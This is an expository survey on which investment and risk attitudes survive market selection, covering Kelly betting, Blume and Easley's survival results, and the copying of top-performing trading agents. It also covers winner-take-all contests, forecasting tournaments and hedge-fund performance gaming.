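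### Odds set by the competitors' wealth

*Selection in asset markets* (Bottazzi and Dindo, 2013) uses a market with two possible outcomes each round and one ticket for each outcome. Suppose the outcomes are heads and tails, and heads comes up 60% of the time. The winning ticket pays the market's entire wealth, which is always 1, and the losing ticket pays nothing. Agents can buy fractions of a ticket, and they reinvest everything they have.

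If agent i holds a share w_i of the wealth and puts a fraction a_i of it on heads, the heads ticket costs whatever the two agents together spend on it:

p = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂.

The tails ticket costs 1 − p. After the toss, the agent's new share is

w_i × a_i/p after heads, or w_i × (1 − a_i)/(1 − p) after tails.

An agent therefore gains share whenever it puts a larger fraction of its money on the winning ticket than the market as a whole does.

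Suppose agent A puts 60% on heads, agent B puts 80% on heads, and they start with equal wealth. The table shows five rounds with three heads and two tails.

| Round | Price of heads | Result | A's share afterwards | B's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | heads | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| 2 | 0.714 | heads | 36.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 0.728 | heads | 29.7% | 70.3% |
| 4 | 0.741 | tails | 45.8% | 54.2% |
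| 5 | 0.708 | tails | 62.8% | 37.2% |

B leads for four rounds and is then well behind. Each head multiplies the ratio of A's wealth to B's by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.2 = 2. The price affects both agents equally, so it drops out of the ratio. The logarithm of the ratio rises by an average of 0.105 per round, and after 50 rounds A typically has 99.5% of the wealth.

Among agents that always invest the same fractions, the winner is the one whose fractions are closest to the true probabilities. The measure of distance is the relative entropy,

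I(a) = 0.6 ln(0.6/a) + 0.4 ln(0.4/(1 − a)),

which is zero at a = 0.6 and equals 0.105 for agent B. The Kelly rule in this market is therefore to divide one's wealth in proportion to the probabilities. At a price of 0.5, agent A's 60–40 split would multiply its wealth by 1.2 or 0.8, exactly as a 20% stake at even money does.

Unlike a bettor at fixed odds, A cannot keep growing at the same rate. Its expected log growth is 0.023 in the first round, when heads costs 0.7. As A's share of the wealth rises, the price falls towards 0.6 and A's growth falls towards zero, because the others have less and less wealth for A to win.

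Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that wealth in such a market moves exactly as beliefs do under Bayes' rule. Suppose a statistician at first thinks a 60% coin and an 80% coin equally likely. After the same five tosses, the statistician would put the probability of the 60% coin at 62.8%, which is A's share of the wealth. The market price is the wealth-weighted average of the agents' beliefs. If no agent is right, the price settles on the belief of the one that is least wrong.

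### Which investment rules win

An agent with logarithmic utility puts the same fraction on heads at any price. Other agents adjust. One that has coefficient ρ and believes the chance of heads is q chooses a so that

a/(1 − a) = (q/(1 − q))^(1/ρ) × ((1 − p)/p)^((1−ρ)/ρ).

As ρ rises, a moves towards the price p, so a very cautious agent nearly copies the market. As ρ falls towards zero, the agent puts almost everything on whichever ticket it thinks is underpriced.

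If every agent knows that the chance of heads is 60%, a ticket on heads will cost 0.6. At that price, agents with ρ of 0.5, 1 and 2 all put 60% on heads, so their shares of wealth never change. Different risk attitudes can then coexist indefinitely, even if agents pass them on unchanged. Risk-neutral agents are an exception because they are indifferent between the tickets at fair prices. Bottazzi and Dindo note that risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents who put all their money on one ticket disappear in finite time.

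This tie between attitudes depends on total wealth being the same after heads and tails. Suppose instead that the coin is fair and the market pays out twice as much after heads. Someone then has to bear the shared risk of tails. A log-utility agent still puts half its money on each ticket, so if it holds nearly all the wealth, half of the money spent goes to each ticket. Other agents who know the odds invest as follows.

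| ρ | Fraction on heads | Typical change in share per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | −1.5% |
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 0.5 | 67% | −5.7% |
| 0 | 100% | total loss at the first tail |

The log-utility agent also gains on any of these rivals when the rival holds nearly all the wealth. This example fits a theorem Blume and Easley proved in 1992. If only one trader both saves at a rate at least as high as anyone else's and divides its investments according to the true probabilities, that trader ends up with all the wealth. Prices are then what they would be if it were alone in the market. It behaves as though it had log utility and correct beliefs.

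A rational agent with ρ = 2 can therefore die out, as it can at fixed odds, and a mistaken belief can prevent this. If it had wrongly believed that heads came up two times in three, it would have put half its money on heads and kept its share.

The condition on saving is important. Suppose agent A in the first example reinvests 85% of its wealth each round and spends the rest, while agent B reinvests 95%. The ratio of A's wealth to B's is now also multiplied by 0.85/0.95 each round, which slightly more than cancels A's advantage from judging the coin better. B wins in the long run even though it puts 80% of its stake on a ticket that pays 60% of the time.

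Paying out too much can also ruin a business that invests well. Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner (1999) on firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm limits the capital it keeps, so a string of losses eventually bankrupts it. The same could happen to trading agents if their owner withdrew everything above a fixed balance.

Evolutionary finance, a branch of economics, studies investment rules without considering the preferences behind them. In *Globally Evolutionarily Stable Portfolio Rules*, Evstigneev, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé model shares that pay random dividends and can be resold. Every investor keeps a fixed proportion of its portfolio in each share and reinvests the same fraction of its wealth as the others, and nobody can borrow. They prove that exactly one rule drives out all other fixed-proportion rules, however little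 wealth its users start with. This rule divides wealth among the shares in proportion to each share's expected fraction of total dividends.

The winning rule divides wealth according to each share's average fraction of total dividends, which can give a different result from using average dividends. Suppose booms and slumps are equally likely. Share X pays $3 in a boom and nothing in a slump, while share Y always pays $1. The average dividend is $1.50 for X and $1 for Y, so a rule based on average dividends would put 60% of wealth in X. But X accounts for 75% of all dividends in a boom and 0% in a slump, an average of 37.5%, so the winning rule puts 37.5% of wealth in X. A dollar earned in a boom counts for less because everyone else is also richer, just as Grafen gave less weight to offspring born when the whole population was growing.

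Evstigneev and colleagues base their proof on the logarithm of the rule's share of total wealth. On average this logarithm never falls, and it rises unless market prices already match the rule. It cannot go above zero, since a share cannot exceed 100%. The rule's share must therefore settle at some positive level, and they show that it reaches 100% if everyone else uses different proportions.

The theorem does not cover investors that respond to prices. An agent that buys every asset in proportion to its market value, like an index fund, always earns the market's average return. No rule can drive it out, and it does not need to know the odds.

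### When wrong forecasts offset caution

*Wealth Evolution and Distorted Financial Forecasts* (LeBaron, 2007) simulates how quickly wealth moves between investors with different attitudes to risk when they choose between a safe asset and stocks. The stock returns resemble those of real markets and do not respond to the investors' trades. Among investors with ρ of 0.5, 1 and 2, those with log utility (ρ = 1) eventually took over, but a clear gap took 30 to 40 simulated years to appear. Even after 500 years, their share of wealth varied widely between runs.

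LeBaron then made returns slightly predictable and gave investors 143 forecasting rules. When the investors had log utility, wealth moved to those using the best rule. When they had ρ = 3, wealth moved to those using a rule that reacted far too strongly to recent returns. Investors using this rule held 55% of their wealth in shares on average, compared with 39% under the best rule. The bad forecasts made them invest more like log-utility investors, so their wealth grew faster, but they were worse off by their own standards. They valued their results as much as a sure return of 2.9% a year, compared with 5.25% under the best rule.

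When LeBaron mixed values of ρ from 0.5 to 2.5 with different forecasting rules, wealth eventually moved to investors with log utility and the correct forecast. Early on, however, it showed signs of shifting towards investors with very low ρ. A short contest could therefore favour bolder agents than a long one would.

Once investors respond to the prices they create, the better forecaster can also lose. In one example by Bottazzi and Dindo, the coin is fair. Agent 1 has log utility and thinks the chance of heads is 25%, while agent 2 has ρ = 0.5 and thinks it is 65%. If agent 1 holds nearly all the wealth, heads costs about 0.25, which agent 2 finds so cheap that it puts 91% of its money on heads. That is further from the correct 50% than the 25% agent 1 bets, so agent 2's share of wealth tends to fall. If agent 2 holds nearly all the wealth, heads costs about 0.65 and agent 2 bets 65% on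 it. That is closer to 50% than agent 1's bet of 25%, so agent 1's share tends to fall.

Either agent can therefore end up with everything, depending on early luck. Agent 2 is bolder and has the better forecast. It wins if it gets ahead early, but its boldness can ruin it while it is small.

Caution can have the opposite effect. Suppose agent 1 still believes 25% but has ρ = 2, and agent 2 still believes 65% but has log utility. When agent 2 is rich and heads costs 0.65, agent 1 puts 44% of its money on heads. Its caution keeps its bets near the market price, which happens to put them closer to 50% than agent 2's. When agent 1 is rich, it pushes the price down to 0.25 and agent 2 gains on it. Each does better when the other is rich, so both survive and prices fluctuate forever, even though the coin stays the same.

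Such investors cannot be ranked in a single order from best to worst. Bottazzi and Dindo add a log-utility agent that thinks the chance of heads is 30%. This new agent drives out the cautious agent that believes 25%, and the log-utility agent that believes 65% drives out the new agent. Yet the agent that believes 65% cannot drive out the cautious one. The result between two agents therefore does not always predict how one of them will do against a third.

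Agents that are equally wrong can also coexist. Suppose two log-utility agents bet on a fair coin, one believing the chance of heads is 40% and the other 60%. Each toss multiplies the ratio of their wealth by 1.5 or by 2/3, so the average change in its logarithm is zero. Blume and Easley show that each agent will repeatedly hold nearly all the wealth, and neither wins permanently.

### When investors choose how much to save

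Traders with log utility won out in Blume and Easley's 1992 model, which fixed saving rates in advance. Later models let investors choose how much to consume and save in each round. According to Blume and Easley, Alvaro Sandroni found in 2000 that, among equally patient traders, every survivor has correct beliefs if any trader does. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended this result to any economy where agents can bet on every possible outcome (complete markets) and total consumption stays between two positive limits. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk do not affect who survives.

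The argument in Blume and Easley rests on marginal utility, written u′, which is the value an agent places on a little more consumption. When agents can make every mutually beneficial trade, two agents i and j end up with

u′_i(c_i) / u′_j(c_j) = constant × (β_j/β_i)^t × P_j/P_i.

Here c is consumption in round t, and β is the agent's discount factor, the weight it gives to the next round relative to this one. P is the probability the agent assigned in advance to the events that happened.

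If agent i has worse beliefs than an equally patient agent j, the right side grows without limit. Agent j cannot consume more than the total, so its marginal utility cannot fall to zero. Agent i's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, which means its consumption falls to zero. ρ does not affect any part of the right side that changes over time. If the two agents are equally patient and both have correct beliefs, the right side stays constant and neither agent's consumption falls to zero.

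Suppose total consumption is twice as high in good years as in lean ones, and an agent with log utility and a more cautious agent with ρ = 2 split it equally in lean years. By the formula, the cautious agent then gets 39% of consumption in good years. It gives up some of its gains in good years to protect its consumption in lean ones. The shares move between these two values but never drift.

The cautious agent with ρ = 2, which died out in the earlier example, can survive here because it saves more. Its portfolio still grows more slowly than the log-utility agent's, but on average the extra saving is just enough to make up the difference. A mix of attitudes can persist in such a market, but selection does not favour the mix, because a population with one attitude would survive equally well.

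The result covers agents with low positive ρ, including those that over-bet. It does not cover risk-neutral or risk-seeking agents, because Blume and Easley assume that the value of extra consumption always falls as consumption rises and grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

They also report a result by Condie (2008) on agents that consider several possible probabilities and plan for the worst of them. When total consumption is constant, these agents can survive by avoiding risk altogether. When total consumption varies, traders with correct beliefs earn the reward for bearing the shared risk and drive these agents out, provided the true probability lies well inside the range the agents consider.

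### Growing and shrinking economies

Attitudes matter again if total consumption grows without limit. Suppose it grows at a rate g per round. Blume and Easley's calculation then ranks agents by

ln β − I − ρg,

where I is the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs and the truth. The agent with the highest total survives. Among equally patient agents with equally good beliefs, this is the one with the lowest ρ. In a shrinking economy g is negative, so the most cautious agent survives.

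Suppose growth is 2% a year and an agent with log utility accounts for nearly all consumption. The ratio of marginal utilities stays constant only if the consumption of an agent with ρ = 2 grows at 1% a year. After a century, the log-utility agent consumes about 7.4 times as much as at the start, and the agent with ρ = 2 about 2.7 times as much. The consumption of an agent with ρ = 0.5 would grow at 4% a year and eventually overtake that of both.

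Blume and Easley point out that the same ranking would hold in an economy with no risk at all, so it is not a reward for taking risks. In this family of utility functions, ρ also measures how much an agent dislikes having less to consume in one year than in another. An agent with high ρ that expects to be richer later wants to consume more now, so it saves less and falls behind.

Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, also finds that the less risk-averse agent survives in a growing economy, and reports that Cvitanić, Jouini, Malamud and Napp found the same in earlier work. Only one agent survives in the long run, as in a model by Hongjun Yan. Muraviev's agents also compare their consumption with a general standard of living. Among agents with the same ρ above 1, the one that cares most about this standard survives, because caring about it makes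 an agent effectively less cautious.

Borovička (2020) modeled agents whose dislike of risk can vary separately from their dislike of uneven consumption over time. In this model, agents with mistaken beliefs can survive alongside agents with accurate ones, or even take over.

Trading agents do not consume, so the link between ρ and saving need not apply to them. If their owner withdraws the same fraction of wealth from every agent, the argument for low ρ in a growing economy no longer holds, and the 1992 result for equal saving rates is more relevant.

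### Simulated investors that save imperfectly

The theorems about saving assume that investors solve a very hard planning problem perfectly. Chen and Huang's *On the Role of Risk Preference in Survivability* simulates investors that can only approximate the solution, using genetic algorithms that repeatedly alter and recombine the best plans found so far. In a market with eight types of investor, only those with log utility still had wealth after 500 rounds. In a second market, with ρ ranging from 0 to 1, investors with ρ below 0.6 had lost everything by round 100, while those with ρ = 0.9 did about as well as those with log utility.

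Typical saving rates were similar for all values of ρ in the second market, but the bolder investors' rates varied much more and were sometimes very low. Chen and Huang think this may explain why the bolder investors failed faster. A log-utility investor saves a constant fraction of its wealth, so its saving rate never drops in this way.

Chen and Huang (2007), in *Relative risk aversion and wealth dynamics*, then widened the range of ρ to between 0.5 and 5 and found a different winner. Investors with ρ = 5 increased their share of wealth from 10% to 35% over 100 rounds, while the share of those with log utility fell towards zero. The winners had lower average returns than the log-utility investors (1.16 compared with 3.30), but they typically saved about 75% of their wealth each round, while the log-utility investors saved 45%.

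In theory, all ten types should have survived, because the market offered a bet on every outcome and payouts were bounded. Chen and Huang attribute the simulation's different result to investors who learn and plan imperfectly. The simulation also made the investors extremely impatient, with a discount factor of 0.45, so their saving rates could differ widely. I would not take the result as evidence that ρ = 5 is a good risk attitude in general.

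*Revisiting the issue of survivability and market efficiency* later removed the saving decision and had traders forecast prices and dividends. Survival still depended more on attitude to risk than on forecasting accuracy in a wide range of market conditions, though not all. Differences in saving therefore cannot be the only reason that attitude to risk matters in simulations.

### Missing bets

An agent with correct beliefs may be unable to profit from another's mistake if the market offers no way to bet against it. Blume and Easley give an example with one asset and two buyers, both with ρ = 0.5. The asset doubles its buyers' money every round. One buyer knows this, while the other always expects it to triple. At this value of ρ, an agent saves more when it expects a higher return, so the first buyer saves 25% of its wealth and the optimist saves 37.5%. Both earn the same return, so the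 ratio of the optimist's wealth to the other buyer's grows by a factor of 1.5 each round. After ten rounds, the share of their combined wealth held by the buyer with correct beliefs has fallen from half to less than 2%.

If the buyers could also bet on whether the asset would double or triple, the optimist would lose its money. The example also depends on ρ being below 1. With ρ = 2, an agent that expects a higher return saves less, so the same optimism would make its wealth grow more slowly.

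### Noise traders and the order of the limits

In two papers published in 1990 and 1991, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued that noise traders, who act on worthless information or misjudge risk, could survive. By taking more risk than well-informed traders, they can earn higher average returns. De Long and his coauthors argued that even if most noise traders eventually fail, a lucky few could grow rich fast enough to raise the group's share of total wealth.

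Blume and Easley reject this argument using a model in which each trader bets on its own coin at fixed odds. Suppose each coin lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. Informed traders put 60% of their wealth on heads and 40% on tails, while noise traders put 80% on heads and 20% on tails. Noise traders' average wealth is expected to grow by 12% a round, compared with 4% for informed traders. But a typical noise trader's wealth shrinks by about 8% a round, while a typical informed trader's grows by 2%.

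Whether the noise traders as a group pull ahead depends on whether the number of traders or the length of time goes to infinity first. They do pull ahead if there are infinitely many traders, but with any fixed number, however large, the group's share eventually falls to almost nothing. Blume and Easley argue that only the second result describes a real market, because the number of traders is always finite.

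They are right about what happens in the long run, but it can take a long time to happen. With 1,000 traders in each group, the noise traders' combined wealth will typically stay ahead for well over a hundred rounds. The noise traders also lose only if each one keeps its own winnings. If a firm regularly divided their money among them, their wealth could keep growing, as it could for the all-in copies. They would do worse with a single asset than with separate coins, partly because their own buying would raise the asset's price.

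### New entrants

Most of these results are for a fixed set of agents. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market in which new agents with random beliefs occasionally replace old ones. The agents bet on a public signal, such as whether a newspaper column will be optimistic, and the chance that it will be equals the agents' average belief that it will be.

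Almost all disagreement disappears within about 75 rounds if agents are never replaced, but it persists indefinitely if they are. Market prices reflect beliefs weighted by wealth, while the true probability is the unweighted average, so agents whose beliefs happen to match the difference between the two earn higher returns for a time. Successful bold bets create very large fortunes, even though all agents receive the same income.

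Agents in this model are bold because they hold strong beliefs, not because they like risk, but the mechanism would also apply to attitudes toward risk. If a firm replaces failed trading agents with randomly altered ones, it will always have some reckless agents, even if selection eventually removes each one. At any given moment, some of them may be among its richest.

### Which attitudes survive in which market

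In the table, over-betting means taking a larger risk at market prices than a log-utility agent with correct beliefs would take.

| Market | Surviving attitudes | Are reckless agents among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Total wealth constant, everyone knows the odds, equal saving | Any ρ above 0 | No: at fair prices, agents with low ρ invest like everyone else |
| Total wealth varies, equal saving, one log-utility agent knows the odds (Blume and Easley, 1992) | Log utility, or agents that invest as if they had it | No |
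| Fixed portfolio proportions, equal saving (Evstigneev and colleagues) | Any attitude that leads to the winning proportions | No |
| All agents misjudge the odds (Bottazzi and Dindo) | Depends on beliefs and early luck; several can coexist | Over-bettors sometimes; risk-neutral agents no |
| Agents choose their saving, complete markets, bounded consumption | Any ρ above 0, if beliefs are correct and patience is equal | Over-bettors yes; the theorem does not cover risk-neutral or risk-seeking agents |
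| The same, but consumption keeps growing | The lowest ρ | Over-bettors yes, because they save more |
| The same, but consumption keeps shrinking | The highest ρ | No, if any agent has ρ of 1 or more |
| Some bets unavailable | Depends on saving; optimists with ρ below 1 can win | Possibly |
| Separate coins at fixed odds, each trader keeps its winnings | Traders closest to the Kelly rule | Over-bettors for a long time, but not for ever |
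| New agents keep arriving (Bouchaud and Farmer) | No final set of survivors | Yes, as long as some newcomers are reckless |

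## Copying the top performers after a short track record

So far, agents have mostly gained copies or capital in proportion to what they earned. A firm with several hundred trading agents might instead rank them by profit, copy the best few and delete the rest, which biologists call truncation selection. In the fastest-growing population that Heller and Nehama describe, no agent is bolder than risk-neutral, but copying the top performers can favour agents that seek out bets that lose money on average.

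### A losing bet that tops the ranking

Suppose 100 agents start with $1 each. Fifty hold cash, and the other fifty stake everything every round, each on its own coin, which doubles the stake with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses it. The bet returns 80 cents on the dollar on average, so even a risk-neutral agent would refuse it. Only an agent with ρ below about −0.32 would accept. At each review the firm makes ten copies of each of the ten richest agents, choosing at random among ties, and deletes the originals.

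After one round, about 20 gamblers have $2 and every cash holder has $1. There is a 99.9% chance that at least ten gamblers have won, in which case winners fill all ten places and the next generation contains no cash holders.

If the firm waits five rounds before its first review, a gambler has a 1% chance of winning all five and staying solvent. On average, about 0.5 gamblers are still solvent by then, and 60% of the time none are. A surviving gambler has $32 and ranks first, but cash holders take at least nine of the ten places in more than 90% of cases.

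| Coins | Review | Gamblers among the ten copied |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | After one round | Almost certainly all ten |
| Separate | After five rounds | 0.5 on average |
| Separate | Every round, with each copy given a fresh dollar | Almost certainly all ten, every time |
| One shared coin | After one round | All ten with probability 40%, otherwise none |
| One shared coin | After five rounds | All ten with probability 1%, otherwise none |

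In the third row, the fresh dollar makes each of the five rounds a separate contest, so no line of gamblers has to survive repeated bets with its own money. The firm expects to lose $10 in the first round and $20 in each of the next four, when everyone gambles, for a total of $90. It would have expected to lose about $34 over five rounds if it had left the original agents alone.

The gamblers would take over even if the firm added no money and divided what was left among the copies, because the deleted cash holders' $50 would help fund them. If each line had to fund its own copies, the gamblers would not take over, because their combined $50 would shrink to an expected $16 after five rounds while the cash holders still had $50.

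At a one-round review, the gamblers' expected share of the places falls to 40% if they all share one coin, but rises to nearly 100% if they have separate coins, because some gamblers always get lucky and fill the list. Independent risk made bold bets safe for a type when the bets were good on average, but here it makes a bad bet look good.

A longer review period makes it harder for gamblers to spread, but copying a smaller share of agents makes it easier. When gamblers are rare, any that are still solvent rank at the top. If the firm copies the top fraction s of its agents every T rounds, a gambler stays solvent with probability 0.4^T and, if it does, gets 1/s copies, so it leaves 0.4^T/s copies on average. Gamblers spread when this average is above 1.

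| Copying rule | Review every round | Every 2 rounds | Every 3 rounds | Every 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Top fifth | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Top tenth | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Top hundredth | 40 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.02 |
| In proportion to wealth | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

A firm that copies only its single best agent out of 100 would need six rounds between reviews to stop this gamble from spreading. With long records, though, copying the top tenth limits gamblers more than proportional copying does, because a gambler with $32 gets ten copies instead of 32.

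Agents that over-bet on a favorable coin take longer to eliminate. If the coin wins 60% of the time, and fifty agents bet everything each round while another fifty stake the Kelly amount, about four of the all-in bettors are still solvent after five rounds, and they hold the top places.

### Winner-take-all contests

Economists had long conjectured that contests with a single winner, such as patent races, produce risk takers. In *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) found that whether they do depends on who competes with whom.

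In Dekel and Scotchmer's first model, a very large population splits at random into groups of m agents. An agent's type determines which gamble it takes. The agent with the highest result in each group leaves m offspring of its own type, and the others leave none. Dekel and Scotchmer call a gamble "favoured" if, in every mixed group, the probability that one of the agents taking it wins is greater than those agents' share of the group. They prove that a favoured gamble takes over the population.

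Their examples for groups of two use three options, each with an average payoff of 1. The first pays 1 for certain. The second pays 1.5 two times in three and otherwise nothing. The third pays 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25. The agent with the higher payoff wins, regardless of the margin. The second option beats the first two times in three, so the risk taker usually wins. But the first beats the third just as often, so caution usually wins there. The third also beats the second five times in nine, so the options can't be ranked from best to worst.

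Gambles with rare high results do better in large groups. Dekel and Scotchmer show that in a large enough group, the winning gamble is the one more likely to exceed any level above some high threshold. The long shot already beats the sure payoff in groups of five.

The losing coin fits the same pattern. In pairs, a gambler beats a cash holder only 40% of the time, so cash holders take over. In groups of four or more, gamblers take over. Groups of three produce a lasting mixture with about 71% gamblers, because each type gains when it is rare. A lone gambler wins 40% of the time, and a lone cash holder wins when both gamblers lose, which happens 36% of the time. Both figures are above one in three.

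In the second model, the best agent in the whole population produces the entire next generation, apart from rare mutations. Dekel and Scotchmer compare a gamble that pays 1 or 2 with one that pays 0 or 2, both at equal odds. The second gamble is worse, but it still dominates the population about half the time. In a large population somebody nearly always gets 2 and chance breaks the ties, so the difference between 0 and 1 hardly ever matters. If agents instead compete within small random groups, the better gamble takes over, because in some groups nobody gets 2 and an agent with 1 beats those with 0.

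A type will dominate a large population of this kind if mutations are rare and it has some chance of a result that its rivals cannot reach. For example, a gambler who reaches $2 has more than a cash holder can ever have. A firm that looks only at its best agent can therefore end up with types that lose money on average, and it learns almost nothing about how badly the other copies of those types fail.

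### A short horizon without a ranking

Short track records favour losing bets only when combined with a rule that rewards rank. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) study an investor who wants to maximise its expected share of the combined wealth it and a rival hold at a fixed date, given the rival's fixed stake. In their example, an asset doubles or halves with equal odds, and the Kelly stake is half of wealth.

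If the rival stakes the Kelly amount, the investor should do the same, whatever the horizon. If the rival stakes slightly more or less, the investor should deviate from Kelly in the same direction when richer than the rival, and in the opposite direction when poorer.

If the rival holds only cash and the contest lasts one round, then by their formula an investor with 10% of the combined wealth should stake everything, one with half should stake 49%, and one with 90% should stake 27%. A small investor's winnings barely change the total, so its share rises almost in line with its wealth and it behaves as if risk neutral. But a large investor's winnings also increase the total substantially, so its share rises by less.

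None of these investors would take the 0.4 coin against a rival who holds cash. Each extra dollar adds less to an investor's share than the last, so a bet that loses money on average also lowers the expected share, even over a single round.

In this example, the best stake does not approach the Kelly stake as the horizon gets longer. Over an infinite horizon, however, any stake that makes wealth grow faster than the rival's is good enough.

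### Laboratories that inherit their success

The gamblers so far were all equally bad and differed only in luck. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates a case in which some risk takers are better than others. The model has 100 scientific laboratories, each equally likely to start as conservative or risky. A conservative lab's project succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns 1 unit of credit. A risky lab succeeds less often but earns between 2 and 20 units when it does.

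Each risky lab had its own success rate. In one version, O'Connor drew a number x between 0 and 1 and set the rate at 0.2x² − 0.02, or zero if that was negative. About a third of risky labs could then never succeed, and the best succeeded 18% of the time. In every round, the simulation closed the oldest of d randomly chosen labs and copied the one with the most accumulated credit among another d labs. A larger d meant stronger selection. O'Connor ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each combination of settings.

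With d = 10 and a prize of 10 units, risky and conservative science won equally often, although a risky lab's expected payoff was only 0.5 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a conservative lab. When the prize was nearly 16 units, the expected payoffs were equal and risky science won every time.

Risky science also won more often as selection grew stronger (higher d), given a prize of 5 units and a 50% chance that a new lab inherited its parent's success rate. O'Connor contrasts this with the philosopher Kyle Stanford's suggestion that fierce competition for jobs makes science more conservative. Competition may make individual scientists cautious while selection among labs favours risk.

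Some of this effect comes from real differences in quality. At a prize of 5 units, the best 5% of risky labs earn more than 0.8 units a round on average, so strictly ranking labs over a long career can identify some worth copying. O'Connor's results on inheritance are consistent with this. With a prize of 7 units and d = 10, conservative science tended to win when new risky labs drew a fresh success rate, and risky science won more often as new labs became more likely to inherit their parent's rate. Heller and Robson's long shots also depended on offspring keeping the prize.

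The 0.4-coin gamblers do not need such inheritance, because cash holders have no time to build up a lead when the record covers only one round. In O'Connor's model, credit accumulates over a lab's lifetime, so steady labs can overtake lucky ones. She presents the simulations as showing how science could become conservative, but does not claim that it did so this way.

### How long luck lasts in a large field

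Even after a hundred results, the best agents may not rank at the top. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 forecasters who each gave probabilities for 100 events, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. When a forecaster with a typical error of 10 points competed against one with a typical error of 15, the more accurate one scored better 78% of the time. Yet the winner of the whole tournament was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

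The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate forecasters scored worse on average, but their scores varied more, and some happened to err in the direction of what occurred. These less accurate forecasters are like the gamblers among the cash holders.

The effect weakens if nobody is very accurate. When typical errors ranged from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters won more often, though less often than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that forecasters err independently. Real forecasters often share evidence and mistakes, so there are fewer separate chances for one of them to get lucky.

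*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) illustrates how long a track record needs to be. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are off by 10 points has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance falls to 2%. Those figures are for a single pair, and in a field of hundreds there are many more chances for a less accurate forecaster to come out ahead by luck.

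### Steady gains that hide rare losses

A longer record works well against the 0.4 coin because most gamblers fail quickly, but it works badly against a bet that nearly always wins. Suppose the fifty gamblers now gain 10% with probability 0.9 and lose everything otherwise. The bet still loses money on average, returning 99 cents on the dollar. But after five rounds about 30 of the gamblers are solvent with $1.61 each, and they fill all ten places. If the firm copies the top tenth, it has to wait 22 rounds between reviews to keep gamblers of this kind from spreading when they are rare.

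Fund managers can build such bets deliberately. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by 10 percentage points a year. Oz sells contracts for $100,000 each that pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. With the proceeds added to the fund, he can cover about 111 contracts, and he puts all the money in government bills yielding 4%.

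In nine years out of ten, the contracts expire worthless and the fund reports a return of about 15.5%. In the other year, the buyers collect $111 million and the investors are left with about $4.5 million. Oz charges the usual fees of 2% of assets and 20% of returns above the benchmark. He expects to earn more than $19 million over five years, and has a 59% chance of going that long without a crash.

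Foster and Young prove that a manager with no skill can copy any record of excess returns by taking fair gambles. To multiply a fund by x relative to its benchmark in one year, the manager takes a gamble that pays x times the money with probability 1/x and otherwise loses it all. Copying a record of several years requires winning every gamble, and the probability of that is 1 divided by the product of the yearly factors.

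| Yearly return above the benchmark | Chance of surviving 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reports do not help. A manager who reports daily needs only a tiny gain each day, so the daily chance of a crash is tiny too, and the chance of surviving the whole period is unchanged.

Foster and Young show that penalizing managers for failure does not separate skilled managers from impostors either. Suppose a manager must deposit a dollar and loses it if the fund crashes. A skilled manager who can beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years could have made 34 cents of extra profit by investing that dollar directly, and so will not run the fund for a smaller fee. An impostor collects the fee with probability 74% and loses the dollar with probability 26%, so a risk-neutral impostor will also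 run the fund for any fee above 34 cents. Any deposit that deters risk-neutral impostors therefore deters skilled managers too.

A firm that copies trading agents does not have to persuade them to take the job, so the argument about imitation applies to it but this argument about fees does not. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, conclude that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers by their returns alone, and that delayed or recoverable bonuses will not stop the gaming unless investors can see managers' positions and strategies. A firm has an advantage over Oz's investors because it can look at its own agents' trades, but it still has to recognise the hidden risk. In their earlier paper, Foster and Young call it extremely challenging to design measures of risk that managers cannot evade with derivatives.

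### Agents that know the ranking rule

Selection can produce gamblers even if no agent understands the contest, but agents that do understand it may also choose to gamble. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event does not happen. If it reports 95% instead, it gets the better score whenever the event happens, so it believes its chance of winning rises from 20% to 80%.

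Some forecasters choose their entries to improve their chance of ranking highly. The winner of a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results told the organisers that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries and then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Being ahead can instead make a forecaster more cautious. MacKay, leading a World Cup forecasting tournament at the University of York with a few games to go, switched to more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated.

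*Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews research in which the share of winners and the review period affect deliberate choices much as they affect selection. Theory predicts more risk taking when a smaller share of contestants win. In an experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy, more frequent feedback made people take less risk when their pay depended only on their own results, and more when they were competing.

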